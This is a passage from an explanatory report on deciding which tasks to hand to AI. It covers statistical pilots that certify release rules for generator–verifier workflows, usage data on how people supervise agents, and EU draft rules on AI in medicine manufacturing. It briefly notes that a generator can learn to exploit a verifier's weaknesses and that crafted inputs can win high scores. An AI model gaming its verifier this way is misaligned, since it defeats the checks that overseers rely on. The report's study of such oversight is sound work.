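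Fifty-nine answers is also only the minimum, and a sensible plan would use a larger sample. A rule with a true released-error rate of 2.5 per cent, half the limit, would release 59 answers without an error only 22 per cent of the time, and a rule with a rate of 1 per cent would do so only 55 per cent of the time.

The company must also choose the sample size in advance. An accountant who finds one error in the first 59 answers might be tempted to continue to 93 and apply the second standard. If the rule's error rate is exactly 5 per cent, this second chance raises the probability of approval from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent.

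### Testing many rules at once

Five thresholds and ten round limits make fifty rules. If the company tested each at the 5 per cent level, an unsafe rule could easily pass by luck, and the company might then choose it because it automated the most work. *Learn then Test* (2021), the closest forerunner of the method, deals with this by calculating a p-value for each candidate setting and correcting for the number of tests. Cho and Sun use a correction called weighted Holm, which works even though the tests share reviews.

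The company gives each rule a weight in advance, and the weights add up to 1. It divides each rule's p-value by its weight and ranks the rules from the smallest result to the largest. The first rule passes if its p-value is no greater than δ times its weight. For each later rule, the cut-off is δ times that rule's weight, divided by the total weight of the rules not yet approved, so the test becomes easier as more rules pass. The company stops at the first failure and leaves that rule and all later ones unapproved.

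The weights favour full-length rules, which allow the maximum number of attempts and so automate the most work at their threshold. With *L* thresholds, each full-length rule has a weight of 1/(3*L*). A p-value of δ/(3*L*) or less is therefore always enough to approve it, however many shorter limits the company also tests. With five thresholds and δ at 5 per cent, this cut-off is 0.33 per cent.

| Errors found | Reviews needed if the rule is the only one tested | Reviews sufficient for a full-length rule with five thresholds |
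|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 112 |
| 1 | 93 | 155 |
| 2 | 124 | 192 |

Shorter rules share the remaining two thirds of the weight. Ten rounds give 45 such rules, and each needs 141 error-free answers to be sure of approval. These figures count only the reviews relevant to each rule. If answers pass equally often at all five thresholds, the company needs about 560 reviews in total to collect 112 for each full-length rule.

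The company chooses the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. If no rule passes, every task goes to an expert. Cho and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this procedure selects a rule whose true released-error rate is at most α. The proof holds for any number of reviews and doesn't require the verifier's scores to be meaningful. It requires pilot tasks to be independent, but later answers to a task may depend on earlier ones.

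With a δ of 5 per cent, a company whose candidate rules are all unsafe may still approve one in up to 5 per cent of pilots. Every such approval is a mistake, so a δ of 5 per cent does not mean that 95 per cent of approved rules are safe. A company that repeats the pilot with one poor workflow after another will probably approve an unsafe rule eventually.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, offer a different guarantee. Their procedure limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over repeated use, whereas the pilot limits the chance of adopting a rule that breaks the tolerance. The procedure can handle a generator that learns to exploit the verifier's weaknesses during a run. But the company needs past runs in which someone has labelled the proposal from every round, which may take far more expert time per task than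 marking one passing answer.

### How many reviews are enough

The number of reviews depends heavily on the quality margin, which is the gap between a rule's true released-error rate and the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a rule with a true released-error rate of 1 per cent has a margin of four percentage points.

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed, because the random error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For an error rate near 5 per cent, 475 reviews give a standard error of about one percentage point. Reducing that to half a point takes 1,900 reviews.

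Cho and Sun confirmed the pattern in simulations with a tolerance of 10 per cent. They kept the automation rates fixed and changed only the quality of the answers. To have a 90 per cent chance of selecting a rule that automated 90 per cent of tasks, the company needed 600 reviews when the margin was five points and 16,300 when it was one point. A better model can therefore save expert time before deployment even if it automates no more tasks.

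A company can also waste reviews by comparing rules that are too similar. In another simulation, every rule had a released-error rate of 2 per cent, and the company tried to pick the one that automated 90 per cent of tasks. It needed 300 reviews when the alternative automated 85 per cent and 5,100 when the alternative automated 89 per cent, even though the wrong choice in the second case would have reduced automation by only one percentage point.

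When the share of answers experts would reject is close to the tolerated limit, even a cleverly designed pilot needs many expert reviews. Cho and Sun prove a lower bound on the number of reviews that applies even if the company can run the AI as often as it likes and choose which answers to review as it learns. They imagine two workflows in which the generator always gives the same answer and the verifier always gives it full marks. Experts would reject slightly less than the tolerated share of answers in one workflow and slightly more in the other. However much unreviewed output the company generates, it can tell the two apart only through expert judgements.

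The formula in their proof gives a lower bound on the number of reviews needed. Suppose α and δ are both 5 per cent, and the company also wants a 95 per cent chance of reaching its automation target whenever a rule with the stated margin can reach it. Any method that guarantees this in every case needs at least about 330 reviews if the margin is 2.5 points, or about 1,480 if it is 1.25 points.

These are worst cases, and a company with reliable prior evidence about its verifier might need fewer reviews. The matching formula for a sufficient number of reviews is too cautious for planning. With five thresholds, ten rounds, a margin of 2.5 points, a target of 50 per cent automation and a five-point gap between rules, it gives about 30 million. Simulating the pilot with plausible error rates would give a company a much more useful estimate of how many reviews it needs.

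### A test on financial reports

Cho and Sun tested the method on *MultiHiertt* (2022), a set of questions about financial reports that combine text with several tables. One question is how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. Answering it requires finding the right division and year, then calculating the growth rate. When the benchmark appeared, models did much worse on it than human experts.

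The generator was gpt-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode switched off, and the verifier was gpt-6-luna, a stronger model. Both saw the full report but not the reference answer. The workflow ran for ten rounds on each question regardless of the scores, so the researchers could later apply different rules to the same answers. Collecting the data took about five hours and cost an estimated $317.

After exclusions, 8,495 questions remained, 7,495 for pilots and 1,000 for checking the selected rules. Accuracy rose from 53.6 per cent in the first round to 78.3 per cent in the second and 88.7 per cent in the tenth. Releasing every tenth-round answer would therefore have meant an error rate of 11.3 per cent, more than twice the tolerated 5 per cent. The researchers used thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, set δ at 10 per cent, and repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of reviews.

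The selected rules were compared with a simple heuristic that needs no expert reviews. The heuristic releases an answer once the verifier has given several high scores in a row.

| How the company releases answers | Automation rate | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 1,000 reviews | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Pilot with 3,000 reviews | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Pilot with 5,000 reviews | 24.17% | 1.20% |
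| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 81.60% | 6.74% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 82.10% | 7.43% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.30% | 0% |
| Five scores in a row of 1.00 | 0.10% | 0% |

The rise from 2.50 to 24.17 per cent occurred because additional reviews gave more pilots enough evidence to approve the same rule, which was available from the start. The rule required a perfect score within ten attempts and automated 25 per cent of the held-out questions. Of the 30 pilots, 3 approved it with 1,000 reviews and 29 approved it with 5,000. In the other pilots, every question went to an expert.

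The steady error rate has the same explanation. The rule released 250 of the 1,000 held-out answers, and three of those 250 were wrong. This is good evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, but it is one measurement rather than a separate confirmation at each budget.

Most of the reviews went to thresholds that failed. The heuristic's results imply that rules at 0.90 and 0.95 would each release more than 80 per cent of answers, so at most about one review in eight, or 130 in a pilot of 1,000, went to the threshold of 1.00. With three thresholds and δ at 10 per cent, the statistical rule could approve a threshold only after 88 answers without an error or 128 with one, so a second error would usually have prevented approval. The verifier scored to two decimal places, so a threshold of 0.97 or 0.98 was possible and might have released more answers than 1.00, but each extra threshold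 would have left fewer reviews for each.

If reviewing an answer takes an expert as long as producing one, a company that automates a quarter of its tasks must process 20,000 tasks to recover the time spent on 5,000 reviews. The pilot takes less extra expert time if it uses live work that experts had to handle anyway.

The heuristics were much cheaper, and the best of the four that broke the limit exceeded it only slightly. A company with a tolerance of 6 per cent might well prefer the rule requiring five scores of at least 0.95, which automated three times as much work. It would still need expert reviews to measure that rule's error rate, which was 5.72 per cent, and it could use the binomial test for that rule too.

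The study's "expert evaluations" were benchmark grades that the researchers had corrected using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and their own checks of the source reports. They regraded 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong. They also excluded 377 questions because they could not reliably determine the answer. No finance department took part in the study, but a real one would receive such questions, and its experts might disagree about them.

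On 1,676 harder questions, no rule was approved in any pilot at a tolerance of 5 per cent, even with 800 reviews. The rule that required a perfect score within ten attempts had a released-error rate of 1.48 per cent in the calibration data, but the pilots provided too little evidence to establish that the rate was below 5 per cent. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, this rule was approved in 22 of the 30 pilots with 800 reviews, and the average automation rate was 10.63 per cent.

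Extra attempts had both effects on the harder questions too. At a threshold of 0.90, 13.46 per cent of answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68 per cent of those that passed later. At a threshold of 1.00, allowing ten rounds instead of one reduced the released-error rate from 6.25 to 1.48 per cent, although the one-round rate is based on only about 32 answers.

### Where the guarantee stops

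The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the pilot tasks. This could stop being true if the manufacturer opens a factory abroad and receives invoices in another language. An attacker could also design an invoice to get a high score, and a random sample of ordinary invoices would not reveal this vulnerability.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested how a change in the mix of tasks affects a similar rule. They had small models answer multiple-choice science questions only when confident enough, with an error limit of 10 per cent. They set the confidence threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For one model, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47 per cent of trials. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports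 the fewest violations when one threshold was certified on ordinary data and another on shifted data, and the stricter of the two was used. That finding still needs confirmation.

Even without any change, an average can hide a group of tasks that the AI handles badly. Suppose a tenth of the manufacturer's released answers concern foreign-currency invoices, and 30 per cent of those are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is 4.8 per cent, within the tolerance. Salem and colleagues addressed this by setting separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions and correcting for the number of tests. One model then stayed within the limit in every trial, but it answered 48 per cent of questions instead of 85 per cent.

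Reviewers' mistakes also affect how the rule performs. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of the labels at random, the same model answered fewer questions and broke the limit less often, because most of the reversals marked right answers as wrong. Tired reviewers are more likely to do the opposite and approve a plausible wrong answer, which makes a rule look safer than it is.

The test also counts every error equally. Charging a box of pens to the wrong account counts as much as treating an €80,000 machine as an everyday expense, which would distort the year's profit. The manufacturer could count only serious errors and set a lower tolerance for them, but a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would require 2,995 reviewed answers without a serious error, even for one rule tested alone.

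A generate–verify workflow can discard a bad draft and try again, but an agent that sends an email on each of ten attempts has sent ten emails. The method could apply to actions if the agent only proposed them and software carried them out after release. Even then, a 5 per cent tolerance would permit fifty wrong payments in a thousand, so the manufacturer would still need risk tiers to keep tasks such as changing bank details out of the pilot.

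*CORA* (2026) applies a related method to the actions of an agent on a mobile phone. It gives each proposed action a risk score and lets the agent carry it out only if the score is below a calibrated threshold. *CORA* limits the harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions, which is less demanding than a limit on the released-error rate. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 50, of which 10 are harmful, the rate is 1 per cent by *CORA*'s measure and 20 per cent among the actions carried out.

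*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores the agent's run as it proceeds. If the score crosses a limit, the system can stop, retrieve information again, use a safer tool or call in a person. This is closer to what the manufacturer needs, because several steps that each look acceptable may together lead to a harmful payment. But the company still has to measure the harm in its calibration runs, and fraud may be too rare to appear in them. Cho and Sun leave authorisation, accountability and auditability to future work, so their method can support a decision to release an answer but cannot establish who was entitled to make that decision.

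### What happens after a model update

The pilot tests a particular generator and verifier with fixed instructions. If the company or its supplier changes any of these, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the new model is better. Cho and Sun's earlier paper also requires a new set of reference failures whenever the generator, evaluator or type of task changes.

Changing the prompt can be enough to push the error rate above the limit. In the science-question experiment, Salem and colleagues kept the old threshold but asked the model to reason step by step. Its error rate rose from 7.3 to 20.3 per cent, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold on questions answered under the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the share of questions answered fell from 67 to 36 per cent.

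Changing the verifier can change what a score means. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and their scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance boundary for 33 per cent of the proposals in the larger test. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. A release rule that relied on such a verifier would pass nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on whether that score met the threshold.

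Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a company switches to a new version of its verifier. The company looks first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in the order of the items, and finally for a uniform shift in the scores. It should not use a verifier whose scores are bunched on one value. If the order has changed, it should rescore the items or keep the old version. If the scores have only shifted uniformly, it can recalibrate. The small check can understate the disruption. For the two GPT versions, it showed 12.5 per cent disagreement at the boundary, compared with 33 per cent in the larger test.

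*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the whole system's behaviour. The company runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests and measures how often the outcome changes, for example from release to expert review. It also tests each update on fresh requests that differ from the usual ones. These tests help the company find decisions to inspect, but they miss cases in which both versions release an answer and only the new answer is wrong.

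These checks can show that an update has changed the workflow, but they cannot renew the guarantee. That requires new expert reviews, because the updated workflow may release different answers. Even if only the verifier is new, its comments can change what the generator produces. If a pilot takes 5,000 reviews and the company must process 20,000 tasks to save that many, a low-volume department whose workflow is updated every few months could spend more time on pilots than the automation saves. A company can reduce this burden by buying access to a fixed model version and keeping it in use while testing the next one. If the supplier withdraws the old version first, experts must review every task until the new pilot is complete.

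## What is delegated in practice: usage data and surveys of tasks

Usage logs and surveys give some idea of how people choose tasks for AI in practice, and the newest logs suggest that many do not reserve it for trivial work. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. A language model sorted the tasks into four tiers by how hard their effects would be to undo, who would see them and how much harm an error could cause. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56 per cent fell into the top two tiers, "consequential" and "high stakes". About a third of all conversations had no such task, so the top two tiers made up roughly 37 per cent of the total.

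The study excluded Anthropic's agent products. The person led in 72 per cent of conversations, while the AI did all or nearly all of the work in 18 per cent. AI-led work was most common for presentation decks (59 per cent) and document conversion (53 per cent), where mistakes are easy to fix, and rare for personal medical guidance (5 per cent). Users accepted output unchanged less often as the stakes rose, from 21 per cent of conversations in the lowest tier to 13 per cent in the highest. This resembles OCBC's arrangement, in which the AI drafts and a person decides. But users reworked the output less in the highest tier than in the one below it, and more of them only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues see a risk that human oversight weakens when the stakes are highest.

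### A million tool calls, judged one at a time

An agent can act before anyone has read a draft, so a deployer also needs data on actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the broadest such data. It samples 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its models into their software. Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's calls into a session, so it had its model, Claude, classify each call separately, using the preceding instructions and conversation. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

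Claude judged that 80 per cent of the API calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

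The 0.8 per cent is a share of calls. The share of tasks that include an irreversible step can be higher, because agents make many harmless calls for each one that matters. If the accounts-payable agent makes 125 calls in a weekly run, 124 to read documents and one to pay a supplier, then only 0.8 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes a payment. Judging calls in isolation also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are, since the edit to the supplier register would probably have counted as reversible.

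The figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the classifications, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only analysing a message that a user had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper limit. However, some customers may review an agent's work later in their own software, where Anthropic cannot see it.

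The risk scores are even harder to rely on. Claude rated the risk of calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2, below deploying fixes to live web applications at 3.6, though a finance director might well rank them the other way round. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

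The Stanford analysis of chatbot conversations has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues tested each classifier question on ten public conversations, comparing the classifier's answers with their own. The answers matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers revised the wording until they matched on all ten. That shows little about accuracy on 250,000 other conversations. Anthropic (2026), describing the programme that supplied the data, warned that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

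### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic found a person involved in 87 per cent of API calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. By contrast, a deployer that followed IMDA's framework would expect to supervise complex work more closely, because the framework counts complexity among its risk factors.

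Anthropic suggests two causes. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, offers some support for the first explanation. One participant felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". But other interviewees said they reviewed complex tasks more carefully. Both accounts could be true if people stop approving steps and check the finished work instead, because a classification of single calls would often miss that final check.

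Complexity is different from risk. Writing a compiler may take hundreds of steps, but the developer can test the result and throw it away. Changing a supplier's bank account takes one step and can be riskier. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people leave the most dangerous actions unsupervised, though it does suggest that requiring approval for every step of a complex task would be hard to keep up in daily use.

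A person can also take part in a session without making the decision that causes the harm. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, and each prompt set off around ten actions. In the accounts-payable example, paying the week's invoices was the clerk's planning decision, and editing the register was an execution decision. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that people who give an agent vague instructions hand over both the work and considerable authority over how to do it.

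How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) compared similar work across its products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat and office products took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. About two thirds of the overall gap in autonomy arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they used it for different tasks. A company that has sorted its tasks into tiers could therefore see supervision fall when it gives employees a new tool, even if nobody decided to change a tier.

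### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's prompt and its next stop.

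Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve actions beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable interpretation is that experienced users have stopped checking actions beforehand and only partly replaced those checks with interruptions that may come too late. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

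A rising interruption rate is weak evidence that people are catching more mistakes, because users interrupt for several reasons. In 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help.

Success rates give the favourable view some support. In the later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Even so, 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by people with intermediate or greater expertise reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of novices' sessions. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool, so the result does not support automatic approval by long-standing users working in an unfamiliar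 field.

Watching an agent and interrupting it suits software work because a developer can usually test a change before releasing it, but the manufacturer's clerk cannot interrupt a payment that the bank has already sent. Supervision also becomes harder when one person runs several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted on behalf of OpenAI, analysed the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. More than 10 per cent of Codex users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

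Among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, 17.3 per cent of those with organisational accounts had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those with personal accounts. Non-developers were the faster-growing group of Codex users, but the largest share of tasks still concerned software. Neither company's logs therefore provide much evidence about how people supervise agents that make payments or draft contracts.

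### How firms restrict the agents they build

Agents that firms build for a particular job often run under tighter limits. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68 per cent carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their output. Three quarters of teams used expert feedback or comparisons between live versions instead of formal benchmarks.

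When selecting tasks, the teams interviewed favoured work whose benefit they could measure, usually by comparing completion times. In the survey, 80 per cent of practitioners cited higher productivity as a reason for building an agent and only 12 per cent cited reducing risk. Many agents did background work that could wait several minutes, such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians. Teams also reported releasing agents to their own employees first, because errors did less harm there and colleagues could notice them. Even agents that served customers typically supported an expert who checked the final output.

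Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. They recruited participants largely through professional networks and events, so they offer the figures as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as estimates of how common each practice is. They finished in November 2025, so the figures, particularly the ten-step limit, may already be out of date.

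Firms appear to give coding agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86 per cent of organisations used coding agents for production code, and 42 per cent trusted them to lead development work with human oversight. Anthropic sells these agents, and "human oversight" could range from approving every change to reading a log once a week.

Formal limits only partly explain how closely people supervise an agent. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted their oversight to the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent, and the time they had. A task that is safe to delegate when a developer has an hour to check the result may be unsafe just before a deadline, even if its risk score is the same. A deployer that relies on review should therefore check whether reviewers have time for it.

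### What workers want automated

Managers and developers usually decide which tasks an agent gets, but the people who do the work may choose differently. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do tasks from their own jobs if it could do them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, even after the survey had prompted workers to consider job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. In 69 per cent of the responses that favoured automation, workers said it would free time for more valuable work.

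Separately, 52 AI experts judged how far the agents of early 2025 could do the same tasks. The researchers combined the two sets of ratings into four zones:

| | Experts judged agents capable | Experts judged agents not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wanted automation** | Green light | Research and development opportunity |
| **Workers did not want it** | Red light | Low priority |

A deployer that considered only capability would treat green-light and red-light tasks alike. Investors may be doing something similar. When the researchers matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products addressed, 41 per cent of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones.

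Workers' objections can contain information that a deployer needs. Of the 28 per cent who expressed negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23 per cent feared for their jobs. A clerk who opposes automatic changes to bank details may remember an attempted fraud that no procedure mentions, or may be worried about redundancy, so the deployer would have to ask why.

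Survey respondents gave their ratings while imagining a system that could do the whole task, so a high rating does not mean they would accept one that gets 5 per cent of cases wrong. The expert ratings quickly became outdated, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), presented 289 US adults with scenarios drawn from 45 uses of agents at home and at work. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional tasks. People who trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money were more willing to automate it. Privacy concerns made no difference once the analysis accounted for other factors.

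### What agents could do

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) rates tasks by what agents could do, rather than by preference or current use. Two Claude models rated 18,796 task descriptions from the US government's database of occupations, based on what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. When the models disagreed, the study used the lower rating.

| Level | What the agent can do | Share of tasks |
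|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | It cannot do or materially speed up any substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| L1, augmentation | It offers drafts, searches or suggestions while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| L2, partial delegation | It completes substantial steps, but a person must do an essential step or review the work | 47.6% |
| L3, full delegation | It completes the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

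Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 per cent of work was at least partly delegable and 2.5 per cent fully so. The first figure counts every task at L2 in full, even though a person still does some of it. Counting only the working time that an agent could take over lowers the figure to 29.5 per cent.

The models also recorded four barriers to full delegation. A task might require physical presence, a legally accountable person, trust built face to face, or access to systems and data that an agent would not normally reach. Access was the most common barrier in office work. Among professionals, it affected 64 per cent of tasks by weight, while accountability affected 45 per cent. In clerical work, accountability affected only 11 per cent.

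Lack of access differs from the other barriers because a deployer can often remove it by granting a permission. Doing so makes more of the task technically delegable, but it also increases the range of actions the agent can take. For accounting associate professionals, the group that includes many bookkeepers, every task was rated at least partly delegable, and tasks making up 35.5 per cent of the total weight were rated fully delegable. Those ratings assume the agent has the access it needs and do not address whether a company should grant it.

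Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity, while long ones tend to include at least one step that needs human judgement or approval. The models estimated both the durations and the levels of delegation, so this pattern comes from their estimates rather than from measured work.

The results depend heavily on the rater. Using only the model that gave higher ratings would have raised the overall figure from 35.2 to 51.4 per cent. In a test on 1,500 tasks, the stricter model placed 37.6 per cent at L2 or above under neutral instructions, but 56.8 per cent when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools. A group led by one of the researchers rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and placed 50 of them at L3. The models had placed 42 of those 50 at L2. The group and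 the models disagreed mostly about whether a person still had to check the finished work, which a deployer has to settle before removing a review.

### Possible, wanted and done

Ratings of what can be delegated to AI only partly match what people delegate. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a correlation of 0.69 between the delegability of occupations and observed use of Claude, where 1 would be a perfect match. Workers' desire for automation matched use less closely. The ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation in the Stanford worker survey by Shao and colleagues accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude.ai use in December 2024 and January 2025. Programmers adopted these tools early, so usage logs reflect who had started using AI as well as which tasks suited it.

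In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that people thought AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupations showed, but less than theoretical ratings implied. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. One-line task descriptions probably omit these requirements.

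The manufacturer can use a capability rating to help choose which accounting tasks to test, and its clerks can point out exceptions that the rating doesn't cover. It can learn from other companies' logs how supervision tends to change once an agent is in use, but not whether a common practice is safe.

None of these sources gives the error rate of the manufacturer's own agent, so the company still needs to measure it in a pilot with expert review. Once the agent is running, the company can avoid the main weakness of the API data by keeping the calls from each payment run together. It should also record who approved or interrupted each step and why, so that it can tell whether its clerks are supervising the agent or approving steps without checking them.

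## What European law requires: medicine manufacturing and high-risk AI

Singapore's voluntary framework lets companies choose which tasks to give an agent and which records to keep, but European rules leave them less choice. For medicine manufacturers, draft rules from 2025 would keep language models out of the most important tasks, however well a model performs. The EU AI Act instead bases duties on how AI is used, so a company that gives an existing agent a new task may have to log the agent's work and assign people to oversee it. In December 2026, the medicine rules were still in draft, and the relevant AI Act duties were about a year from taking effect.

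### A draft rule against language models in critical work

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors judge them against an official guide with annexes on particular subjects. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new Annex 22 (AI) and on revisions to Annex 11 (computerised systems) and the chapter on documentation. An inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted all three with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspectorates, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

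PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* defines a use of AI as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Only models that are static (they do not change as they process new data) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input) may be used for critical work. A camera system that accepts or rejects tablets could meet both conditions. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft makes no exception for cases where a person checks the output. They may be used for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the results suit their purpose.

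AI agents run on language models, so the draft would exclude them from all critical work. A medicine maker could still use the accounts-payable agent to pay invoices, because paying an invoice has no direct effect on a medicine. The draft might rule out letting the agent edit the supplier register if the register also records which suppliers the company has approved to provide ingredients, because a wrong edit could then affect the product.

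For models that remain eligible, an expert in the process approves a description of the intended use and sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must first measure how well people do the job. Developers must not train the model on the test data, and PIC/S discourages using generative AI to create test data or labels. In their financial-reports experiment, Cho and Sun corrected many of their labels with the help of a coding agent, a practice PIC/S would discourage.

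If a model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a guess. This resembles Cho and Sun's release threshold, but the draft does not specify a tolerated error rate or a method for choosing the threshold. After any change to the model or the process, the company must assess whether to repeat the tests and justify any decision not to repeat them.

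A company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs an operator's decision, but it must then monitor the operator's training and consistency and keep records of the reviews. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is.

Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern across them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the reviewers compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. Some should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products and relied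 on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it illustrates why the draft would also have companies test relevant subgroups, such as individual sites, and check regularly whether inputs still match the intended use. A reviewer who sees one rating at a time cannot tell that a site never gets a high rating.

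Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. In *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), EMA aims to send final texts of Annexes 11 and 22 to the Commission by the end of the year. Annex 22 should then come out in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI. The final text may differ considerably from the draft on the point that matters most for agents.

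### For and against excluding a class of model

The draft of Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting with the EMA in February, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that might allow language models in critical work under a robust, risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). Regulators took no position. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents objected to a categorical ban on any technology. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the company intends the model to do, and which controls and oversight it has in place.

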